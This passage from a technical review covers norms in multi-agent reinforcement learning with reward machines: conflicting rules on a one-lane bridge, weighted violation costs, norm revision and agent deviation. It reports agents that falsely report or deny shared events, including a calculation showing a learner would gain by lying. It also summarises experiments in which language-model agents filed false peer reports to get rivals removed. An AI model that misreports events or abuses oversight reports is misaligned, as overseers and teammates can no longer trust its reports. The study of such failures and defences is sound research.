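Each rule refers to both crossings, so both are shared events. At the start, E's machine has no transition for "E crosses" and W's has none for "W crosses", so neither event can occur in the parallel composition. Of the 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, the composition can reach only the initial one, which isn't final. So no sequence of events leads to success, although "W crosses, E crosses" completes E's machine and the opposite order completes W's.

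On a real bridge, the robots can still break the rules. If the designer adds a "broken" state to each machine, the combined machine has five reachable states:

| Current state | E crosses | W crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Both waiting | E broken, W free to go; −1 for E | E free to go, W broken; −1 for W |
| E broken, W free to go | – | E broken, W done |
| E free to go, W broken | E done, W broken | – |
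| E broken, W done | – | – |
| E done, W broken | – | – |

Whichever robot goes first breaks its rule, which allows the other to comply. If neither moves, neither receives a penalty, unless the duty to cross has a deadline.

A larger penalty doesn't help. Suppose crossing earns each robot a reward of 1 and breaking the order carries a penalty of p. The robot that goes first gets 1 − p, and the other gets 1. If p is above 1, both robots wait forever. If p is below 1, going first is better than never crossing, but each robot still gets more if the other goes first.

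Projecting a team machine that can reach success can't produce this conflict, because any sequence that completes the team task also completes each agent's part. The conflict can arise when different people write the individual machines, or when someone later adds a rule to one. Trapasso and Jonsson's planning method would also expose the problem, because a partial-order plan can't require each of two acts to come before the other.

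The designer has to check all the norms together, because norms that are compatible in pairs can still conflict as a group. Suppose robot 1 may cross only after robot 2, robot 2 only after robot 3, and robot 3 only after robot 1. All the robots can cross under any two of these rules, but none can cross under all three. If each norm is a three-state reward machine, ten norms have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of states, which a computer can search easily.

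### When the environment causes the conflict

The combined machine allows events in any order that the rules permit. If it can't reach success, the robots can't comply on any map where crossings occur one at a time. But even if it can reach success, the map may still prevent them from complying.

Suppose the designer drops E's rule, so that E may cross first and W must follow. The machines now allow both robots to comply. But W waits at the east end, where E has to leave the bridge. If the road there is also too narrow for two robots and W can't reverse, E can't finish crossing until W moves, and W must not cross until E has finished.

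To find this conflict, the designer needs to combine both machines with a model of the environment in a product. Each state of the product is a triple (s, u, v), where s is the robots' joint position and u and v are the states of the two machines, which extends the pairs (s, u) used for a single learner. The designer then checks whether any reachable triple has both robots across without a rule having been broken. With 100 positions per robot and two four-state machines, the product has 100² × 4² = 160,000 states, compared with 16 for the machines alone.

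A causal automaton like the one Corazza and colleagues used can replace the full model if an expert already knows that E can't cross before W. If nobody has noticed the narrow road, the problem will show up only in a model that includes the road.

Finding one successful path shows only that the robots have some chance of complying. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a similar product to calculate the highest probability with which a single agent can obey all its norms. If this probability is 0, every policy achieves the maximum, so the calculation gives no basis for choosing among them.

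Varricchione and colleagues use a simplified game in which each action makes certain facts true and others false. By assumption, the game excludes joint actions in which one agent makes a fact true while another makes it false. For example, if E's action opens a gate and W's action closes it, no joint action combines the two. A designer who expects such clashes has to decide what happens when they occur and model it another way.

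This assumption concerns the effects of actions, not the content of norms. If the goal formula contains contradictory requirements, the method produces no machines. The designer then knows the requirements are incompatible in the game, but not which to change. The narrow road is a different problem, because a game that lets E cross while W waits is not a safe abstraction of the real bridge.

### Weighted violation costs

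When an agent can't obey all its norms, Kasenberg and Scheutz let it suspend some of them at a cost. They write each norm as a temporal-logic formula with a weight and convert the formula into an automaton. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If the agent suspends a norm, the automaton stays in its current state for that step and the agent pays the weight. The total violation cost is

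C = Σ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The agent looks for a policy with the lowest expected cost. Because a suspended automaton doesn't enter an error state, the norm applies again as soon as the agent stops suspending it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), prevent injury to humans (40,000) and don't talk to people while they are speaking (5). The discount factor is 0.99.

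| Scenario | Cost of the alternatives | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps making messes and the battery is limited | Brief suspensions of the cleaning norm, or a permanent one once the battery is empty | Cleans as long as it can, then recharges |
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries in three steps | Waiting: 2.97; vacuuming: 200 | Waits, and cleans the other room if necessary |
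| Broken glass could injure the person, and the robot can't give a warning | Ignoring it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuuming: 200 | Vacuums up the glass |
| The same, but the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone | Warning and leaving the glass: 103.96; vacuuming: 200 | Gives the warning and leaves the glass |

In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8. The penalty for interrupting is therefore 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, while the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

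This choice depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. At 0.995, the same calculation gives about 204 for the warning and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable.

The scenarios show that the method can give sensible answers when someone chooses sensible weights. They involve one agent that knows all the environment's probabilities. The method also needs much more computation as norms are added, because each norm doubles the number of choices at every step. With four norms, the robot has 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for each ordinary action.

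### Strict priority

When norms are weighted, many small violations can outweigh a single serious one. A strict order of priority prevents this, because the agent considers a lower norm only when choosing between policies that do equally well on the higher ones. But even a tiny risk of violating the highest norm then outweighs everything below it, as with the self-driving car that never leaves the garage. Kasenberg and Scheutz discuss a strict order but leave it for future work.

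Lawyers have long used general principles to decide which of several conflicting norms prevails. Vasconcelos, Norman and Kollingbaum (2009) formalise two of them for software agents. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher authority prevails, and under *lex posterior*, the later norm does.

Olson and colleagues resolve conflicts between norms by considering both when each norm was given and how specific it is. For sensitive matters such as medical records, their assistant treats every act as forbidden unless the user has allowed it. A later permission creates an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition. A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission does. A narrower prohibition creates an exception to a permission regardless of which came first. Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never classify the same act as both permissible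 and impermissible.

This consistency doesn't solve the crossing-order conflict. In their system, norms only block or allow plans the agent already has, so a duty to cross counts as permission to cross. If the designer states this duty first and the two order rules afterwards, the later prohibitions prevail and neither robot may cross. If the duty comes last, both robots may cross at any time and the order rules have no effect.

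The designer could instead give E's rule priority over W's. W then goes first and breaks its own rule. Unless the designer also changes W's machine, W receives a penalty for following that priority.

### Who sets the weights

In the vacuum-cleaning example, the weights determine what one robot does. If the norms bind different agents, the weights also determine which agent has to break a norm.

Suppose a planner minimises the weighted number of violations on the bridge, with a weight of 2 for E's rule and 1 for W's. In 100 pairs of crossings, W goes first every time and commits all 100 breaches. With the weights reversed, E commits them all. If the robots' owners choose the weights, each has an incentive to exaggerate the weight of their own robot's rule, because the robot with the heavier weight always gets to comply.

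Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment. The total is 100 breaches whether W always goes first or the robots take turns, so the planner may choose either.

A planner that keeps the objectives separate can record breaches as a pair, with E's number first, and distinguish (0, 100), (50, 50) and (100, 0). None of these is better than another for both robots, so someone still has to choose. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025), which models decisions in reinsurance, uses separate reward components for capital efficiency, portfolio risk, inconsistencies between agents and norm violations. For analysis, it also combines them into one global reward, which again requires deciding how much each component counts.

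A higher authority could make this decision for the bridge, following *lex superior*. The owners could also agree on a payment to the robot that goes first, much as in the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues. Either way, someone must settle the matter before the robots start learning, because their rewards depend on it.

### Revising the norms

The group can change conflicting norms instead of choosing between them each time they conflict. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) treats the problem as a choice of which norms to keep and which to modify or remove, and lets the user set the policy for that choice.

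Dell'Anna and colleagues define types of norm revision by how they change the set of behaviours that violate the norms. A relaxation shrinks this set, a strengthening enlarges it, and any other change is an alteration. The designer can relax a norm by making it apply in fewer situations, demand less or end sooner.

One example is a ten-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, where the system's objective is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so it cannot meet the objective. At 20 km/h, it would need 30 minutes. If the 15 km/h limit applies only to the first half, a car needs at least 20 minutes for that half and must then average at least 20 km/h on the rest to meet the objective.

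Dell'Anna and colleagues also consider cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5. This makes more drivers break the limit, which serves the objective, but the norm still forbids them from doing so. A learning agent would also break the norm more often if the penalty were smaller, and its reward machine would still record the breaches.

One possible alteration for the narrowed road reverses the cars' roles, so that c1 waits, c2 moves, and c1 pays the fine for a breach. Dell'Anna and colleagues warn that the effects of an alteration are hard to predict, and they report no experiments.

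On the bridge, the designer can relax both order rules by applying each on alternate days. E must wait for W on odd days, and W must wait for E on even days. The rules then never apply together, and the robots share the waiting. The machines need an extra event or initial state to show whether the day is odd or even.

Revising a rule removes the conflict itself, but somebody has to detect the problem and have the authority to change the rule. Alcaraz describes a system by Campos and colleagues that automates part of this work by adding a layer that adapts norms based on past cases. Revising a reward machine also makes some of a learning agent's value estimates wrong, so the agent needs more training before it follows the new rule reliably.

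### Machines that reward opposed outcomes

If E and W are racing to cross first, nobody needs to reconcile their machines, but we still need to work out what the robots will learn. Researchers model this as a stochastic game, which is like a cooperative Markov game except that each agent has its own reward. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

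Hu, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines in Stochastic Games*, give each of two agents its own reward machine. In their introductory example, a variant of Pac-Man, each agent must reach its own power base and then capture the other. Only the agent that visited its base most recently can make a capture. The winner's machine outputs 1 and the loser's outputs −1.

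The agents learn over triples (s, u₁, u₂) of the joint position and both machine states. Each agent keeps one table of values for itself and another for its opponent. At every step:

1. Each agent treats the values of all joint actions in the current triple as a one-step game, called a stage game, and calculates a Nash equilibrium for it.
2. The agent usually plays its most likely action in this equilibrium, and sometimes a random one.
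3. The labelling function outputs the events, and both machines move and output rewards.
4. The agent updates the values for both players.

The update for player j is

Qⱼ(s, u₁, u₂, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, u₁, u₂, a₁, a₂) + α [ rⱼ + γ Nⱼ(s′, u₁′, u₂′) ]

Here Nⱼ is the value player j can expect if both players play the equilibrium of the next stage game. It replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning.

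Hu and colleagues prove that the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. Each agent must observe the other's position, action, machine state and reward. The agents must try every combination infinitely often, with suitable learning rates. Either every stage game during learning must have a global optimum, or every one must have a saddle point. At a global optimum, both players get their highest possible value. At a saddle point, neither player gains by changing its own strategy, and neither loses if the other changes.

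These conditions suit cases where the agents completely agree or completely oppose each other, but not the crossing-order conflict. Suppose the penalty for going first is 0.5. The following table simplifies the conflict to a single decision and lists E's reward first. If both robots enter at once, each gets −1.

| | W goes | W waits |
|---|---|---|
| E goes | −1, −1 | 0.5, 1 |
| E waits | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

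The game has two equilibria in which one robot goes and the other waits, and a third in which each goes with probability 0.2. None is a global optimum, because each robot does best when the other goes first. None is a saddle point either, because in each, one robot can hurt the other by changing its strategy, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. If the robots settle on different equilibria, they may both go or both wait.

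Hu and colleagues tested their method in three versions of the capture game on a six-by-six grid. In the first version, one agent, called the ego agent, had to visit its own base, destroy its opponent's base and then capture the opponent. In the other two, it also had to return to its own base before the capture. The opponent only had to reach its own base and capture the ego agent, but it started far from that base. In the third version, the opponent's starting position varied.

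The method reached equilibrium after about 7,500 episodes in the first game, 1,000 in the second and 1,500 in the third. Hu and colleagues compared it with two versions of an older equilibrium-learning method and two of a neural-network method. In the first game, the older method also reached equilibrium when it had a record of which events had occurred, but it took 12,000 episodes. None of the comparison methods reached equilibrium in the other two games.

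These results support the use of reward machines for competitive tasks with several stages. But Hu and colleagues designed each game so that the ego agent would win at equilibrium. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when two agents have to choose between equilibria that favour different sides.

Requiring agents to observe each other's machines and rewards is also demanding. Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, assume that each agent knows only its own machine and learns to predict what the others will do. They prove that learning with tables converges, and report that their two algorithms learn from less experience than existing methods in cooperative, competitive and mixed settings.

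Learning may converge to an equilibrium that the group doesn't want. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) looks for equilibria that are good for the agents as a whole. In the bridge example, this criterion rules out the equilibrium in which the robots choose randomly but leaves both of the others, because the robots' rewards add up to 1.5 whichever goes first.

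A designer may also be able to add rewards, up to a limit at each step in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*. Suppose this limit allows a bonus of 0.6 for E if it goes first on its turn. E then gets 1.1 for going first and W still gets 1 for waiting. Both robots now get their highest possible reward, so the stage game has the global optimum that the convergence theorem requires. A fixed subsidy for each position can't alternate the bonus between the robots, so the designer needs a machine that remembers whose turn it is.

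## What breaks when an agent deviates

Even if the norms are compatible and the rewards are well chosen, an agent may break down, leave for a better reward elsewhere or misreport what happened. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) call compliance one of the most important and most ignored issues for systems of norms. They point out that agents can also fail to comply by accident, for example because a message doesn't get through.

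### A partner that never arrives

Suppose A3 breaks down on its way to the red button in the buttons task while A2 is already on the button. In training, a simulated partner joined A2 after 3.3 steps on average, so A2 learned to wait. A2 therefore stays on the button until the episode ends (after 1,000 steps in Neary and colleagues' experiments), and A1 keeps waiting for the red region to open.

A2 chooses its actions based on its position and machine state, and neither changes while it waits. It therefore behaves the same on the 500th step as on the first, although a long wait is strong evidence that something is wrong. Suppose one partner in ten never comes, and the others arrive with probability 0.3 at each step. After ten steps without a signal, the probability that the partner will never come rises from 10% to 80%, and after 20 steps it is over 99%. A2 can't use this information because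 its machine doesn't count steps.

All three individual machines output 0 in such a run, as they would if the agents were merely slow. The rewards therefore don't show that A3 broke down or that A2 did its part.

### Denials and false reports

A shared event moves the machines only if all the agents that share it report it. In the published experiments, these reports are always true, because the labelling functions calculate them from the agents' positions and machine states, and the agents choose only their moves. Reports may be false if a sensor fails, or if the agents have different owners who control what their agents report.

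The table shows what a single agent could do to each shared event in the buttons task, assuming the other agents are honest and their machines are ready for the event.

| Shared event | Agents that can block it alone | Agents that can fake it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pressed | A1 or A2 | A1 |
| Green pressed | A2 or A3 | A2 |
| Red pressed | A1, A2 or A3 | A2 if A3 is on the button; A3 if A2 is on it |

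Faking is easy because waiting agents agree by default, and blocking is even easier because one denial is enough. A1 can block the red button press even though it doesn't help press the button.

If A2 denies the yellow press once, the team only loses time, because no machine changes state and A1 still has a reason to stay on the button. The team is stuck only if A2 keeps denying the press.

A single false report can ruin the run. Suppose A2 is on the red button, and A3 reports the red press while still on its way there. A1 agrees by default, so all three reward machines change state. A2 and A3 each receive their reward of 1, which ends their parts of the task. A1 sets off for the goal, but the red region is still closed, and neither teammate has any reason left to open it. The method has no later step that would correct the machines' states to match the environment.

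A3 also gains by lying. If it is ten steps from the button and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for an honest press is worth only 0.9¹⁰ (about 35%) of the reward for an immediate false report. An agent that could choose its reports as well as its moves would therefore learn to lie.

Nothing checks events that belong to only one agent. Once A1's machine has registered the red press, A1 could stay where it is and report that it has reached the goal. Sensors at the buttons and the goal would prevent both kinds of false report, but the team would then depend on the sensors.

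### After a breach of an invariant

In Varricchione and colleagues' machines, a breach of the invariant sends every agent's machine into the error state, even if that agent was doing its part. In that state, no action earns or loses reward. If W enters the one-lane bridge when E is one step from the far end, E then has no more reason to finish crossing than to turn round.

Once one agent in a team of ten breaks the rule, the other nine can break it without a further penalty. With an "until" goal, a single agent can also deprive the whole team of its reward of 1.

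### Getting in the way

An agent can obstruct its teammates without causing any event. Suppose A3 parks in the only passage to the green button. The labelling function has no event for a blocked passage, so the machines don't register the obstruction and the run just looks slow.

Neary and colleagues assume that each agent moves independently of the others, which rules out one agent blocking another. Their theorem still holds if A3 blocks the passage, since it only relates the team's outcome to the individual outcomes. But A2 trained alone on the map, where it may have reached the green button in almost every run, and with A3 in the way it never reaches it.

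In the Repairs task in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, an agent could block a teammate by accident. A small reward for the team's success gave the blocking agent a reason to move.

This remedy may not work if the agent benefits from the obstruction. If A3 gets 0.1 from the team reward but gains 0.3 by keeping A2 out, A3 will stay. The designer could add an event for a blocked passage and penalise the agent that causes it, but would have to anticipate each way of obstructing a teammate.

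### What the theorems still cover

Neary and colleagues' theorem about synchronised agents applies to every sequence of joint states, including those in which an agent stays away or acts at the wrong time. If the team fails, at least one individual machine also outputs 0. However, this doesn't identify which agent caused the failure, because when A3 breaks down, all three agents get no reward.

The theorem requires truthful reports. Suppose A3 falsely reports the red press and A1 then falsely reports reaching the goal. All three individual machines output 1, even though A1 has not moved. The team machine reads the true positions and outputs 0.

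Varricchione and colleagues' theorem about matching rewards is narrower because it covers only event sequences that can occur while everyone follows the synthesised strategy. Even a short delay can produce a sequence the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose the goal is to have two lamps on. Agent 1 can switch on the left lamp and agent 2 the right, and each sees only its own lamp. In the simplified game, the strategy works only if both agents act in the first step, since neither can wait for a lamp it can't see. The team machine therefore has a single transition, which requires both lamps to come on in the same step.

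If agent 2 is one step late, each individual machine still outputs 1. The team machine, however, has no transition for lamps being turned on one at a time. If a machine stays in its current state when no transition applies, the team machine outputs 0 even though both lamps are on.

The lower bound on the team's probability of success also fails in this example. If agent 2 is always one step late, each agent completes its part with probability 1, so the lower bound for the team is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. But the team machine never outputs 1. Varricchione and colleagues state the bounds for any joint policy, but their proof uses the theorem about matching rewards, which doesn't apply to these sequences.

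Neary and colleagues' format avoids this problem because its machines read one event at a time. A team machine for the lamps would have a path for each order of events.

### What the others can achieve without a defector

Alternating-time temporal logic can describe what any group of agents can achieve, whatever the others do. For example, the formula ⟨⟨A1, A2⟩⟩ ⊤ U Goal means that A1 and A2 can reach the goal without relying on A3. This is false in the buttons task, because pressing the red button requires A3. But A1 and A2 can press the yellow and green buttons even if A3 does nothing.

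Varricchione and colleagues use only formulas about the whole team, so a designer can't use their method to answer such questions. They do this because they study fully cooperative tasks, and they mention tasks that are not fully cooperative as future work.

Formulas about what smaller groups can guarantee would be useful for norms. On the one-lane bridge, E can guarantee by itself that the two robots are never on the bridge together, but only by staying off it. If W can drive onto the bridge at any time, E can't guarantee that it will cross without W breaking the rule. A designer would then know that E needs either W's compliance or a barrier.

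A strategy for a smaller group is also more complicated. When everyone follows the plan, the simplified game can unfold in only one way, so the strategy is a single sequence of steps. If some agents may do anything, the strategy must include a branch for each of their possible actions. It must also work in the worst case, so the method may find no strategy even when the other agents would usually cooperate.

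### Giving up in time

A designer can let an agent stop waiting by adding a transition to a different plan and states that count the steps it has waited. Suppose the agent could finish alone in ten steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. As before, one partner in ten never comes, and the others arrive with probability 0.3 at each step. The agent should keep waiting as long as one more step of waiting is worth more than leaving now. With these numbers, it should wait 11 steps and then finish alone.

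An agent that waits indefinitely completes its part in 90% of runs, while one that leaves after 11 steps completes it in every run. But leaving raises the expected discounted reward only from 0.73 to 0.74, because a reward after more than 20 steps is worth little, so the agent has only a weak incentive to learn when to leave. The designer may prefer to set the limit in the machine, so that the partner's arrival no longer counts after the 11th step. This adds 11 machine states, or 5,500 table entries on a ten-by-ten grid.

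Training has to change as well. The simulated partner should be absent for entire episodes, so that the agent experiences long waits in which the partner never comes. Lowering the probability of 0.3 would not have the same effect, because the partner's chance of coming at each step would still not depend on how long the agent had waited. Neary and colleagues didn't train agents this way, so their experiments don't show how well agents would learn from absent partners. The designer would also have to estimate how often real partners fail.

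The designer can also replace the error state with repair states, such as "W must back off" on the one-lane bridge. This state could give both robots a duty, so that E must drive on while W backs off. A penalty for each robot still on the bridge after a set time seems safer than a reward for leaving, because the robots could earn the reward repeatedly by causing new breaches. Neufeld and colleagues' travelling merchant learned a duty of this kind, but it was the only learner, and the two robots would have to learn complementary manoeuvres.

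These repairs work only if the team has an alternative. If A3 breaks down in the buttons task, nobody else can help A2 press the red button, so a time limit would only let the others stop waiting.

### Spare agents and voting

The team can also prepare for failures by having more than one agent able to do each part. *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* studies when a task divided among agents can still succeed after some events fail. In control theory, success depends largely on whether the team has redundant ways to cause an event or tell other agents that it happened.

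Suppose a task has three parts and each agent breaks down independently in 10% of runs. With one agent per part, the team succeeds in 0.9³, or about 73%, of runs. With a spare agent for each part, it succeeds in 0.99³, or about 97%. Adding the spares doubles the team to six agents, and each pair needs a convention about who acts first. The spare must also observe whether its partner has done the work.

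Synchronisation becomes less reliable as more agents share an event, because each of them must confirm it. If each confirmation gets through with probability 0.95, an event shared by two agents registers 90% of the time, and one shared by three 86%.

The team could register the event when at least two of the three agents confirm it. The event would then register more than 99% of the time, and one agent could no longer block it. But voting works only if the agents observe the event independently. In the buttons task, A1 always agrees to the red press while it is waiting, so A1 and A2 could register the press without A3. Votes from three cameras pointed at the button would work better than votes from the three agents. A voting rule also differs from Neary and colleagues' synchronisation, so their theorem would need a new proof.

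### Which agents have to comply

A designer who can't prevent deviations can work out how many the group can tolerate. Ågotnes and colleagues study three ways to describe this:

- the sets of agents whose compliance is necessary or sufficient for the norms to be effective;
- the proportion of the agents that must comply;
- a logical formula that describes which combinations of compliant agents are enough.

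On the one-lane bridge, both robots must follow the rule against entering while the other is there, because either can break it alone. The rule that at least one robot must report a loose plank is satisfied if either robot reports it, even if the other doesn't.

Proportions are useful when the agents are interchangeable. Suppose ten robots share a power supply of 12 units, and each draws one unit if it obeys the rule and two if it breaks it. The supply can support two offenders but not three, so at least 80% of the robots must comply.

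A formula is more precise when the agents have different roles. If the team in the buttons task had a spare agent, A4, that could replace A3, the condition would be "A1 and A2 and (A3 or A4)". A later version of the work, *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, adds a logic for reasoning about compliance.

These ideas come from research on norms in general, but a designer could apply them to a team machine with an error state. The designer would combine the machine with a model of the environment, let the non-compliant agents take any action, and check whether the machine can reach the error state. With ten agents, there are 1,024 possible sets of compliant agents. The designer can skip many of them if the norms only forbid actions. In that case, once a set of compliant agents is enough to make the error state unreachable, any larger set that contains it is also enough.

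A group's average compliance can hide one agent that repeatedly breaks a norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that infer shared norms from one another's behaviour, assuming that everyone complies at least a certain proportion of the time. This proportion is an average over all agents and all steps. With ten agents, 100 steps and a tolerance of 5%, the group can commit 50 violations and still meet the standard, even if one agent commits them all by breaking the norm on half of its steps.

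This tolerance is useful because a few lapses don't make the agents abandon a norm. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, the agents maintained their norms even as newcomers replaced experienced members. But a standard based on averages would be too weak for the one-lane bridge, where a single breach can cause a collision.

### Peer reporting among language-model agents

A group may also want to respond to agents that break its rules. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates this work into monitoring behaviour, assessing the type of disobedience and choosing appropriate enforcement. A reward machine can monitor events, but it outputs the same penalty for a mechanical fault as for a deliberate breach unless the designer defines separate events for them.

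*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested a system in which agents monitor one another. The agents were language models that received their norms as written instructions, and a language model judged whether they had complied, so the experiments involved no automata or reward machines. They are still relevant to the false reports described above, because the agents could choose what to report.

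The experiments simulated three environments, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' approval, or fished in a shared lake. Their norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. An agent could report another for breaking the norms, and any agent the system removed earned nothing from then on. The researchers ran eight 15-round simulations for each setting.

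Half of the agents in each group were meant to comply and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt produced the bad agents in four ways. They trained some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They gave the others one of three prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon. The four methods and three environments gave 12 settings.

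Under the simplest rule, a single report removed an agent. On social media and among the chatbots, the agents with the bad training filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse the reports. In the fishing task, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting served the agents' own interest there, because overfishing by others reduced their catch, whereas on social media they benefited from removing any competitor.

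In the fishing task, even agents prompted only to win at all costs filed so many false reports that the system removed most agents within three rounds.

### Better rules for handling reports

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest rule, called Naive, with four others:

- Checked: a small language model examines each report, and the system removes the accused agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
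- Backfire: the system also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote: reports count for more if the reporter's earlier reports were valid.
- EscRepVote: the same, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

Under RepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. The reputations of everyone who reports the same agent are added together, and the language model examines the case once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger this, but one false report lowers its reputation to 1/2, so its next report is not enough alone.

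An agent can exploit this formula by mixing valid and false reports. If half of its reports are false, its reputation settles at about 1/2. EscRepVote replaces f with a sum that grows faster. If the first false report counts three times, the second six, the third nine, and so on, an agent with three false reports and no valid ones has a reputation of 2/21, or about 0.10, compared with 0.33 under RepVote. With ten valid and ten false reports, its reputation is about 0.07.

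The next table shows how well each rule distinguished agents that broke the norms from agents that did not. Random removal would score 1, and higher scores are better. The first three score columns are for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
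| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Checked did better than Naive in 11 and tied with it in the other, although the paper's text reports an improvement in all 12. Backfire did best in all three environments when the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the reports, because it removed them for doing so. But it also removed good agents that made honest mistakes, and its score for the chatbots with bad training was worse than random.

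The reputation system, EscRepVote, also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 settings, but in one setting it needed 71% more.

These results support keeping a record of each reporter's reliability when false reports are likely, but they come from simulations in which every agent was designed to be either good or bad. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the language model that examines the reports, but they didn't test this.

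### Applying this to a team with reward machines

If a norm concerns events that a reward machine can read, the designer could use the reward machine instead of the language model and have it replay the record. This would avoid errors of interpretation, but the result would still be wrong if an agent had falsified the record. A reputation system would therefore need some events that a sensor can confirm independently.

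Removing an agent also affects a team differently from a group of competitors. The marketing agents and chatbots competed with one another, so when one was removed, the others could carry on and even benefit. In the buttons task, the team can't succeed without A3, and the other agents would wait for A3 to confirm every event they share with it.

To continue after removing A3, the designer would have to give its events to a spare agent, derive a new individual machine, and repeat the bisimilarity check if the event sets had changed. If there is no spare, a fine is more practical than removal because it keeps A3 in the team and gives it a reason to behave better.
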